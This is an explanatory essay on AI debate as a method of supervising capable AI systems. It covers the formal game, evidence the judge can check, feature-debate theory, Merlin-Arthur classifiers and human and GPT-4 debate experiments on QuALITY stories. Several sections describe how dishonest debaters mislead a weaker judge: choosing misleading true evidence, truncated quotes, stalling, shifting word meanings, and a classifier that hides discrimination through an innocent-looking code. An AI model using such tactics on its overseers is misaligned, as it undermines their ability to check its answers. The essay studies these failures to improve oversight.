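# Anchoring AI Debate in Evidence the Judge Can Check

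## How a debate's outcome can depend on the judge or on the world

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) picks the winner, and training reinforces what the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers already train AI systems by having people compare outputs, so that the system learns to produce what people prefer. This works for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to program by hand but easy to recognise. It stops working when the output is a proof thousands of pages long, because a person cannot tell whether the proof is sound or only looks sound. Debate adds a second system, as capable as the first, with an incentive to find flaws and show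 them to the judge.

A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, so if confident phrasing persuades the judge, training will produce confident phrasing. Some designs therefore give the judge something to check, such as a pixel from a hidden image, a verbatim quotation, or the output of a program. Defining the game formally helps show how much such evidence reduces the verdict's dependence on the judge.

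### The rules of the game

The simplest version of Irving and colleagues has five rules.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

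A human judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the agent's opening answer.

Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The full case is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to read, and the debate follows one path through it, with each agent choosing the branch that most weakens the other's case. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that she could not defend Alaska against Bali.

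The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a story, while the opponent needs to refute only one. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. Where it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth, as convincingly as they can, at every equilibrium of the game. Training aims at an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Real debaters fall short of equilibrium. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that even its skilled human debaters sometimes misread the story they were arguing about.

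### The verdict as a function of the judge

Now replace the judge with a function H. It takes the question q and the statements, and returns 1 if Alice's claim stands and 0 if it falls. Suppose Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y. Alice wins if some x exists such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y that Bob could choose. With more turns the pattern repeats: Alice picks the statement that is best for her, Bob the one that is worst for her, and so on to the end. The verdict under best play is then

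V(q, H) = max over x₁, min over x₂, max over x₃, … of H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) present a mathematical model of debate and point out that a zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same expected payoff. So it makes sense to speak of *the* equilibrium verdict.

The right-hand side contains only q, H and the list of permitted statements. Changing H can therefore change V even if the facts that q asks about stay the same. If the judge always sides with the longer statement, the longer statement wins. If nothing can change the judge's belief that Bali is the best place on earth, Bali is the winning answer, and with enough training both agents will open with it, so an observer would see two expert systems in complete agreement.

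The best-known theorem about debate is consistent with this. Irving and colleagues show that optimal play solves any problem in PSPACE under a suitably chosen fast judge. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.) The proof starts from the problem and picks a judge H to fit it, so it shows that a good judge exists but doesn't show that a particular person is one. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether people judge well enough. They worry especially about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepted its conclusion. They also expect behaviour near the equilibrium to depend critically on the judge and the judge's instructions, such as how much credit to give a better argument relative to a flaw the opponent exposes.

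A debate's outcome can safely depend on H when H contains everything that determines the correct answer. For example, two agents can debate who wins a game of Go by playing it out, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score. This works because the rules determine who wins. Depending on H becomes a problem when the question is about something outside the judge's head.

### Letting the world in

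Write w for the state of the world, and E(w) for evidence that w fixes: material that a debater may show or withhold but cannot fake. The verdict becomes

V(q, w, H) = max over x₁, min over x₂, … of H(q, x₁, x₂, …, E(w))

where the judge sees only those pieces of E(w) that the debate brings out. Kovařík and Carey build the same separation into their model. The debaters see the world w and the judge does not. After the arguments the judge runs one experiment, and learns from it that w belongs to some smaller set of worlds. They do not treat the judge as a third player. The judge is a parameter J, which can set the legal answers, the rules of argument, the choice of experiment and the payoffs, but has no influence on w or on what an experiment would show.

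The world can also affect a debate's outcome by determining what the debaters are able to do. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), two biased economists argue before a politician about raising the minimum wage. The economist with more supporting historical examples has more freedom in answering the politician's questions, so the politician can design a game that measures this freedom and infer who has more examples. The scheme presumably fails if an economist can make up examples.

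With w and H apart, a design faces a test in two halves:

- **Hold the world fixed and vary the judge.** If the verdict moves, the judge's opinion is doing some of the deciding.
- **Hold the judge fixed and vary the world**, so that the true answer changes. If the verdict stays where it was, the debate is not tracking the world.

A coin flip can illustrate both cases. Alice and Bob can see the coin but the judge cannot, and the question is whether it landed heads. One possible judge leans towards heads, and another leans towards tails.

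| Judge and coin | Verdict if the coin shows heads | Verdict if the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leans to heads, coin stays covered | heads | heads |
| Leans to tails, coin stays covered | tails | tails |
| Either judge, a debater can uncover the coin | heads | tails |

While the coin stays covered, the debate fails both halves of the test, because the verdict changes with the judge but not with the coin. More eloquent debaters would not help, since any argument they could make when the coin shows heads they could also make when it shows tails, and the judge would respond to it in the same way. Once either debater can lift the cover, the one who is right about the coin will lift it, and a false answer will lose before either judge.

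Irving and colleagues use the covered coin to make this point, and add that debate works only if whatever the agents reveal "cannot be a lie". If Bob can show the judge a photograph of the coin but can also forge one, the photograph is no better as evidence than his saying "tails", and the first two rows of the table apply again. The judge also has to look at the coin and accept that its upper face settles the question.

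The outcome also depends on how much evidence the debaters can show. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which the world is a long list of features and the question is about the value of some function of them. Each debater gets N statements, each of which truthfully reveals one feature. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help, so the judge's final estimate equals the truth, whatever the judge believed at the start. With N + 1 relevant features this guarantee disappears, and in the worst case the answer can be as wrong as possible.

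Suppose there are N + 1 covered coins, and the debate is about whether the number of heads is odd. Neither debater can uncover all the coins alone, and either can refuse to help by uncovering something irrelevant. If one coin stays covered, a judge who thinks it equally likely to be heads or tails learns nothing about the answer from the other N. But a judge who expects tails and a judge who expects heads will give opposite answers with equal confidence after seeing the same N coins, so the judge's prior decides the outcome even though all the evidence is genuine.

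Experimenters can run the first half of the test by changing the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) did this with AI judges. In one condition, debate seems to have had opposite effects on two judges that started out almost equally accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the second change (p = .068) misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited human judges with different prior beliefs about the disputed claims.

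Accuracy is only a rough guide, because a judge who is right on 85% of the questions before the debate can finish with a respectable score without learning anything from it. The judge's prior knowledge is part of H. It may well match the actual world, but it would be the same if the coin had landed the other way.

Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this condition in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate.

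### Where opinion still gets in

Few questions can be answered just by looking, so debaters usually have to break a large claim into smaller and smaller ones until they reach a leaf question, which is small enough to answer directly. The oracle is whatever answers a leaf question: a person, a program, a search, a sensor or an experiment. The combining rule turns the answers to leaf questions into an answer to the main question.

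Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains. The leaf question is whether this number is prime, the oracle is a routine primality test, and the combining rule is addition. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

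No one's opinion enters that example, but in most other debates opinion can enter at three points, the first of which is the leaf question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let their oracle represent human judgement, search results, camera or sensor readings, or the outputs of other software. Their theorems don't depend on which of these is used, but the result of the two-part test does, because a thermometer reading changes with the temperature and a person's guess may not. In much of the theory, a person answers the leaf question. A human judges the last round of the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, likewise rely on simulated human judges at the leaves. They expect the judges' random mistakes to average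 out over training, but worry about systematic ones.

Opinion can also enter through the combining rule. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI system that defends a modelling assumption in a social science paper. The judge would accept the assumption if most of the correct published papers in the field supported it, so each leaf question is about one paper and the rule is a majority vote. In their framework, all parties agree on the rule at the start, and people must be able to confirm by their own judgement that it fits the question. Someone has to decide that a majority is the right standard. If 60 of 99 papers support the assumption, a judge who requires a simple majority accepts it and a judge who requires two thirds rejects it, even though every leaf answer is the same. Irving and colleagues are confident about rules as simple as addition,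 but much less confident about weighing different lines of evidence in general.

The last way the outcome can depend on the judge is through ambiguous wording. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe trials with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019 in which ambiguity was a persistent problem. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7) and divides them into those up to 5 and those "between 5 and 10". If 5 can belong to both groups, each smaller claim is true but the total is wrong. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know which point will be attacked. The copy has to say whether "between" includes 5, and either answer exposes the error. Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol in their sketch lacks this safeguard, so a term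 could change its meaning from one smaller claim to the next without any judge at a leaf noticing.

Barnes and colleagues had the same trouble with an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement stays the same. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement increases, but this does not imply that the water spills over. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked. The judge could use a ruler to check whether the water rose, but no measurement would settle which meaning the debater had intended.

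## Revealed pixels of a hidden image

Irving and colleagues published their proposal with a small experiment that used a hidden picture instead of a covered coin. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shown in white on black. Both debaters saw the whole digit, but the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed and had to decide which debater had named the digit correctly.

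Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in words, so Irving and colleagues had the debaters reveal pixels instead. Debate is meant for systems more capable than their judge, but few such systems existed. Hiding the image from the judge gave the debaters more knowledge instead, and the missing pixels stood for whatever a more capable system would understand and a person would not.

### The digit game

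Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, before any debate took place. For each training picture, they randomly chose six pixels from those with ink on them. The network received the positions and brightness of these pixels and learned to name the digit. On new pictures, again with six random inked pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels per picture, reached 48.2%. Random guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%.

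They then froze the judge, because training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels during the game, and debate is supposed to work when nobody has them.

In each game one debater was honest and the other lied. Both named a digit, then took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six in total. The judge's network gave every digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won, regardless of the other eight scores. Neither debater could alter a pixel, but the liar could pick the most misleading ones. In Irving and colleagues' illustration, the picture is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge chooses 5.

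The debaters were not trained. Instead, a program chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move it ran 10,000 such trials, each ending with a call to the judge's network to see who would win. The debaters could therefore test their moves on the actual judge before making them. This approximates the very strong play that training is supposed to produce eventually, and it gives the liar ample opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

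Irving and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In the first, the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. They played nine games for each picture, one for each false digit, and counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because search results are noisy, taking the best of nine favors the liar, so they averaged three runs for each lie. Without averaging, the honest debater's results were about one point lower. In the second version, the liar made no commitment. The judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar.

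| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate with a committed liar raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the players, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Accuracy rose even though half of the chosen pixels came from a player trying to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues reason that a picture of a 5 probably contains more pixels that make a convincing 5 than pixels that make a convincing version of any other digit.

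The results are much weaker when the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit. If the image is a 5 and the liar has committed to a 6, the honest debater only needs pixels that separate a 5 from a 6. Without that commitment, the same two or three pixels have to rule out nine alternatives, and the liar can start by suggesting a 6 and finish with an 8. The uncommitted version is more comparable to the judge's unaided score, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. By that comparison, debate adds 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, but less than 3 with four pixels when the honest debater has to move first.

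### Why the best lies were 8 and 9

When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern. In debates with a committed liar, the successful lies were concentrated on two digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

A calculator display illustrates what probably happened. Suppose the display shows a 5, the liar says "8", and the debaters may reveal only lit segments. An 8 lights all seven segments, so the honest debater can't reveal any segment that rules it out. Revealing either of the two segments that are dark in a 5 would refute the lie, but the rules forbid it. A 9 is the next best lie, because its lit segments include all those of a 1, 3, 4, 5 or 7.

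Handwritten digits vary more than a calculator's, and a real 5 may have ink where few 8s do, which is presumably why the honest debater sometimes wins these games too. But the digit game had the same restriction. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank, black pixel where an 8 needs ink. Irving and colleagues think this restriction likely explains the cluster. They did not report a version that allowed black pixels, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

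If this is right, some of the liar's wins result from the rules, and a small change to the rules would remove them. Absence is unusually easy to prove in pictures, though, because one black pixel proves that a stroke is missing, and most claims of absence can't be proved with a single piece of evidence like that.

A judge that drew inferences from what the debaters left out might have worked even under the original rules. If a debater who claims an 8 never reveals any ink at the lower left, such a judge could infer that there may be none. Economic models of disclosure rely on this kind of inference, but the MNIST judge never learned to make it because it was trained on randomly chosen pixels. It treated the debaters' pixels as if they were random too.

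### One pixel each

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play all three roles. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles on a blank canvas to show where things are. Anything they say may be a lie. Each debater can also reveal only one pixel of the photograph during the debate, and this pixel is always genuine.

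One pixel gives almost no evidence about whether an animal is a cat, but it can expose a false claim about the image. Suppose that Alice, who is honest, says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the rectangle shows a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob now has to accept her point or lie about the colour of the pixels there. If he lies, Alice can win by revealing one of those pixels.

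The threat of revealing a pixel works even if neither debater carries it out. When Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it is brown, he can win the debate immediately by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true. Alice knows this before she speaks, so she has no reason to lie about colours, and neither does Bob. Between them they could describe hundreds of pixels accurately without revealing any. Irving and colleagues conclude that the real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

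This reasoning holds only if the penalty for a proven lie is harsh. If a debater could apologise and carry on, the opponent would have used up their only pixel and could not expose the next lie. The reasoning also applies only to claims that a pixel can contradict. Kovařík and Carey imagine a dispute over a brown patch, which one debater calls a dog's ear and the other calls a collar on a white cat. Revealing a pixel settles the dispute if they disagree about that pixel's colour. But if they agree on every colour and disagree about what the patch is, revealing a pixel doesn't help, and the judge has to rely on knowing what ears and collars look like.

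There is little evidence that honesty wins this game. Irving and colleagues played it informally at OpenAI and report that the honest side tends to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, because people need time to make up a detailed and consistent false picture. A machine might not have this difficulty. The researchers left formal experiments for later, along with a similar game in which the hidden object is a Wikipedia page and each debater can reveal one word.

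### A world made of features

Kovařík and Carey modeled their feature debates on the digit game, using lists of features. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. The question is about the value of a function f, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, the value is 1 or 0.

The debaters announce answers a₁ and a₂, then alternate until each has revealed N features. The judge starts with a probability for every possible world, updates correctly on each revealed feature, and finishes with an estimate f̂, the average value of f over the worlds that are still possible. The first debater's payoff is

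|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's is the negative of this. Each gains when the judge's estimate ends up close to their own answer and far from the opponent's.

All reveals in this model are truthful, for the same reason that nobody lies about colours in the cat-or-dog game. The opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could check and punish it. Like the MNIST judge, this judge ignores the fact that an interested party chose the evidence.

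How well such a debate works depends heavily on the question. In one example, each of ten features is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each debater can reveal three of them.

**Is any feature 1?** If one is, the honest debater reveals it and settles the question. If all ten are 0, the honest debater can show only three 0s while the opponent wastes turns on irrelevant features. Seven features stay covered, so the judge still gives "yes" a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99.2%, compared with 99.9% before the debate.

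**Are all features 1?** This is the same problem with 0 and 1 swapped. A single 0 refutes the claim. But if all ten features are 1, the honest debater can reveal only three of them, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. "Is this digit an 8?" is similar, since every stroke must be present and one gap refutes the claim, but the rules of the digit game did not let debaters use a gap as a refutation.

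**Is the number of 1s odd?** As with the covered coins, the judge stays at 50% if even one feature is hidden, because that feature is as likely to change the answer as not. Three reveals from each debater therefore don't help the judge, who would need to see every feature.

| Question about K features | Reveals needed if the answer is yes | Reveals needed if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is any feature 1? | 1 | K |
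| Are all features 1? | K | 1 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | K | K |

These questions also show why the guarantee for N relevant features fails for N + 1. For the average case, Kovařík and Carey use the odd-or-even question, where a debater's best answer is "1/2" although the truth is always 0 or 1. For the worst case, they let features take any value between 0 and 1 and ask whether N + 1 of them all equal 1. The judge assigns this probability zero until the last one is revealed, so if it is true, the debate ends with the largest possible error.

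### Speaking last, stalling, and easier questions

The odd-or-even question behaves differently if the judge expects 0s. Suppose the judge thinks each of the ten features has only a 1% chance of being 1, but all of them are 1. Before any reveal, the judge gives "odd" a probability of about 9%. This rises to 92% after the first 1 is revealed, falls to 7% after the second, and rises to 93% after the third. The judge is confident throughout but switches answers with each reveal, so whoever speaks last can choose which answer the judge ends on.

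Kovařík and Carey have a general result about speaking last. Let L be the judge's final estimate under best play when the second speaker pushes it down, and U the estimate when the second speaker pushes it up. L is never above U. If a coin toss decides who starts, the best answers for both debaters are exactly those between L and U, so the worst-case error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of this interval, which is at least half of U − L.

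This gives experimenters a warning sign that is easy to check, because they can swap the order of speaking without knowing the right answer. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The digit game fits this pattern. With four pixels, the honest debater's win rate differs by 17 points depending on who starts if the liar is uncommitted, and by 3 points if the liar is committed. But a small gap doesn't prove that the debate works. In the odd-or-even question with fair features, L and U are both 1/2, so the debate is useless even though the order makes no difference.

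Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct a question with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix built into it. In a debate over whether a bridge is safe, for example, one debater might reveal a report of a cracked beam. The judge would then think the bridge much less likely to be safe, and the honest debater would have to use a turn to reveal the record of the repair. Both documents are genuine, and together they leave the judge's estimate where it started. In a worse version, each problem takes several reveals to explain away, and the judge may lose patience before the honest debater finishes.

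Debate is much better suited to questions where every feature is an independent piece of evidence for or against a claim, as when each answer to a questionnaire comes from a different respondent. The pieces then add up on a logarithmic scale of odds. Each debater reveals the strongest pieces on their side, and the order of speaking no longer matters. The remaining error is the difference between what the two sides had left to show. Debates can also end early, once the trailing debater's best remaining evidence could no longer close the gap.

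Another favourable case is a question whose features matter less and less. Kovařík and Carey let debaters reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, and each digit halves the range in which the feature's value can lie. If the second feature can affect the answer half as much as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on, then the error after each debater has made N reveals is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L now stands for how strongly the answer depends on the features overall. After sixteen reveals each, the bound is L/16.

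### Adding claims to reveals

The odd-or-even question looks hopeless because feature debate allows only reveals. Suppose the debaters may also make claims, as they do in the cat-or-dog game. Alice says that an odd number of the million covered coins show heads, and she has to write down whether the running count of heads is odd or even after each coin. If her final answer is false, the tally must go wrong somewhere. For example, it might read "odd" after both coin 500 and coin 501, although coin 501 shows heads. Bob names coin 501, the judge uncovers it and compares it with those two entries, and Alice loses. If her tally is correct, Bob has no such error to point to.

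Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general version of this. They count the bits a judge must read from the input and the debaters' messages combined. If a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes out the value of every gate, and the other points to one that is wrong. Most of the bits the judge reads identify that gate. The researchers estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits.

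The number of bits the judge reads cannot fall much further. For any question that depends on all n bits of its input, the judge needs to read at least about log₂(n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether the input has an odd or even number of 1s. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most three bits if the judge is to be right two times out of three.

In the tally game, the judge's expectations about coins are irrelevant, because one coin and the rules of odd and even decide the outcome. But this works only if the question has steps that everyone accepts and the debaters can carry them all out. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave realistic ones as an open problem.) The digit game, by contrast, needed a judge that had learned from examples, because there is no agreed list of steps that leads from the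 pixels of a handwritten digit to the verdict "5".

### What the judge reads into a true pixel

The judge has to learn from training which digit a revealed pixel supports, whereas any judge who knows heads from tails can read an uncovered coin. Suppose somebody had trained the MNIST judge on pictures with the labels for 5 and 6 exchanged. The debaters still couldn't fake a pixel. But when the image showed a 5, each well-chosen pixel from the honest debater would help the opponent, and the search program would find that saying "6" wins.

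Training can also go wrong in a subtler way, as Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. They study a classifier, Arthur, that sees only the parts of a picture that a helper, Merlin, selects. If every picture shows either a boat or an island, along with both sea and sky, training Merlin and Arthur together can lead to a code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur is then always right, and every patch is real, but a patch of sea is not evidence of a boat because the island pictures contain sea too.

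To prevent this, they add an opponent, Morgana, who also selects real parts of the picture but tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur does not know who sent a patch, and may answer "Don't know!". Morgana can show Arthur the sky behind a boat and use the code to mislead him, so Merlin has to find patches that really distinguish the two classes. Unlike the MNIST judge of Irving and colleagues, Arthur learns from evidence chosen to mislead him.

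Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on pairs of MNIST digits. In one example, the pixels Merlin selected from a 4 also appeared in 13 images in the collection, all of them 4s. The researchers also proved a lower bound on how informative Merlin's selections are, based on how often Merlin convinces Arthur of the right class and how often Morgana fools him. The bound was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but much looser when he could show only a few, as in the digit game.

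Wäldchen and colleagues then tried to bring the code back on purpose, using census records instead of pictures. Arthur had to accept only men. Merlin could show him one entry from each record and was penalized for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur successfully discriminated using entries that looked harmless. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. The researchers raised the penalty until Merlin stopped, and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

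## Certified quotes from a story the judge has not read

Later experiments hid a long story from the judge instead of a picture, and their judges could read the evidence without the special training that the digit judge needed. The debaters read the whole story and argue over the answer to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the short excerpts they reveal. Software guarantees that these excerpts, called certified quotes, are verbatim, so debaters can't make up a passage, though they can still pick a misleading one.

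The stories come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Question writers read a story and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other readers then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds. For the debate experiments, researchers chose questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right. They also favoured old science fiction, because a judge cannot work out invented events from general knowledge.

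### Student debaters at New York University

Michael and colleagues ran the first version that clearly worked at New York University in 2023. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports the results. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting. The judge began by stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate.

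A debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotes. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of it in a round. A consultant, who had no opponent, could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

If a debate went on long enough, the judge could end up reading most of the story. To discourage this, Michael and colleagues charged the judge for every extra round:

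score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge with full confidence in the correct answer scores close to 0, while one who gives it a probability of 1% loses more than 6 points. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length.

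The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, took the place of the students. People judged every session.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
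| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). The highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty. With GPT-4, the two methods did about equally well. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the students, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was a repeat.

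Debate between people was also the only setting in which judges scored better on average than they would have by answering "fifty-fifty" at the start. In the other three settings, judges were right most of the time, but the scoring rule penalized them for extra rounds and penalized confident mistakes heavily.

### Why an unrefuted claim can stand in for a quote

Consultants quoted more per round than debaters and revealed 5.8% of the story over a whole session, compared with 3.5% in debates. Their judges were still less accurate than the debate judges. The 3.5% is about 970 characters, far too little to follow a plot, so the debate judges must have relied on something besides the quotes.

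Michael and colleagues suggest that they relied on claims that nobody refuted. Suppose Alice says the captain never leaves the ship. To prove this with quotes, she would have to reveal the whole story. But if she is wrong, Bob can refute her by quoting one sentence in which the captain goes ashore. If Bob has the chance to do this and does not, the judge has some reason to believe Alice, even though neither debater has quoted anything. The threat of revealing a pixel works the same way in the cat-or-dog game.

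A little arithmetic shows how much the opponent matters. Suppose the judge thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that the opponent would refute a false claim with probability r and never manages to refute a true one. If no refutation comes, the probability that the claim is true rises to

1 / (2 − r)

If an opponent catches nine in ten false claims, the probability that an unchallenged claim is true rises from 50% to 91%. If the opponent catches half of them, it rises to 67%. Consultancy has no opponent, so r, the share of false claims caught, is zero, and the probability stays at 50% however often the consultant repeats the claim. That would explain why consultants fall back on quotes.

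The inference requires an opponent who knows the story, notices the false claim and still has a turn to answer it. The judges did not always allow that turn. In 33% of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues propose making the judge wait at least one more round in both situations. They also mention a more cautious rule under which a debater wins only by giving positive proof. This protects the judge from incompetent opponents, but Alice could then hardly ever establish that the captain stayed on board.

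### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each kind, and tagged each with one or more causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant knew where it was but had no reason to show it, and there was nobody else who could. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

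In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it.

The researchers find these numbers encouraging for debate. More skilled debaters should overlook less evidence, while more skilled consultants should hide it better. The table fits this: with people in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change is statistically significant, and the second may largely reflect GPT-4's lack of skill at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when its assigned answer was wrong and only 74% when it was right. Michael and colleagues also point out that dishonest debaters would become more skilled along with honest ones. Judges may sometimes have succeeded because dishonest students missed a winning lie or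 gave up too early. Such mistakes are hard to find in a transcript because the reader would have to think of the better lie.

### A verbatim quote that misleads

Certification guarantees that the quoted words are in the story, but it doesn't cover the words that come next. One of the published consultancies shows how much those words can matter.

In the story "Muck Man", doctors can rebuild a person's body to survive on another planet, and the rebuilt person is called a changeling. The question is about the primary benefit of becoming one. The correct answer is efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers. The opening speech included the certified six-word quote "advantages of changeling bodies were greater".

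The next sentence in the story begins with "unfortunately". Few people wanted such a body, even for high pay, so a law let convicts serve one year as a changeling instead of five years in custody. The advantages in the quote were real, but they mostly benefited the companies that needed workers.

An opponent could have corrected this in one turn by quoting "High pay lured few" together with the clause about the law. The two passages total about 200 characters, within the 250 a debater may quote. The judge would not have needed to decide which debater sounded more trustworthy, because both quotes would be genuine and the longer one explains the shorter one.

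There was no opponent, so the judge had to do this work. The judge asked the consultant to expand the quote, and the consultant supplied the words before it. The judge asked more questions, and the judge's probability for the wrong answer rose to 75%. The law did not appear until the consultant's sixth speech, although in the story it comes about twenty words after the original quote. The judge eventually reached the right answer, which Michael and colleagues describe as atypical for a consultancy.

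In the debate about a second story, "The Cool War", an actual opponent answered the dishonest debater. Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The dishonest debater argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave this answer 70%. The honest debater argued that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats, and cited later passages. Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and they are soon arrested and complain that a Russian has framed them. The judge ended at 99% for the scapegoat answer, and noted that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the later evidence.

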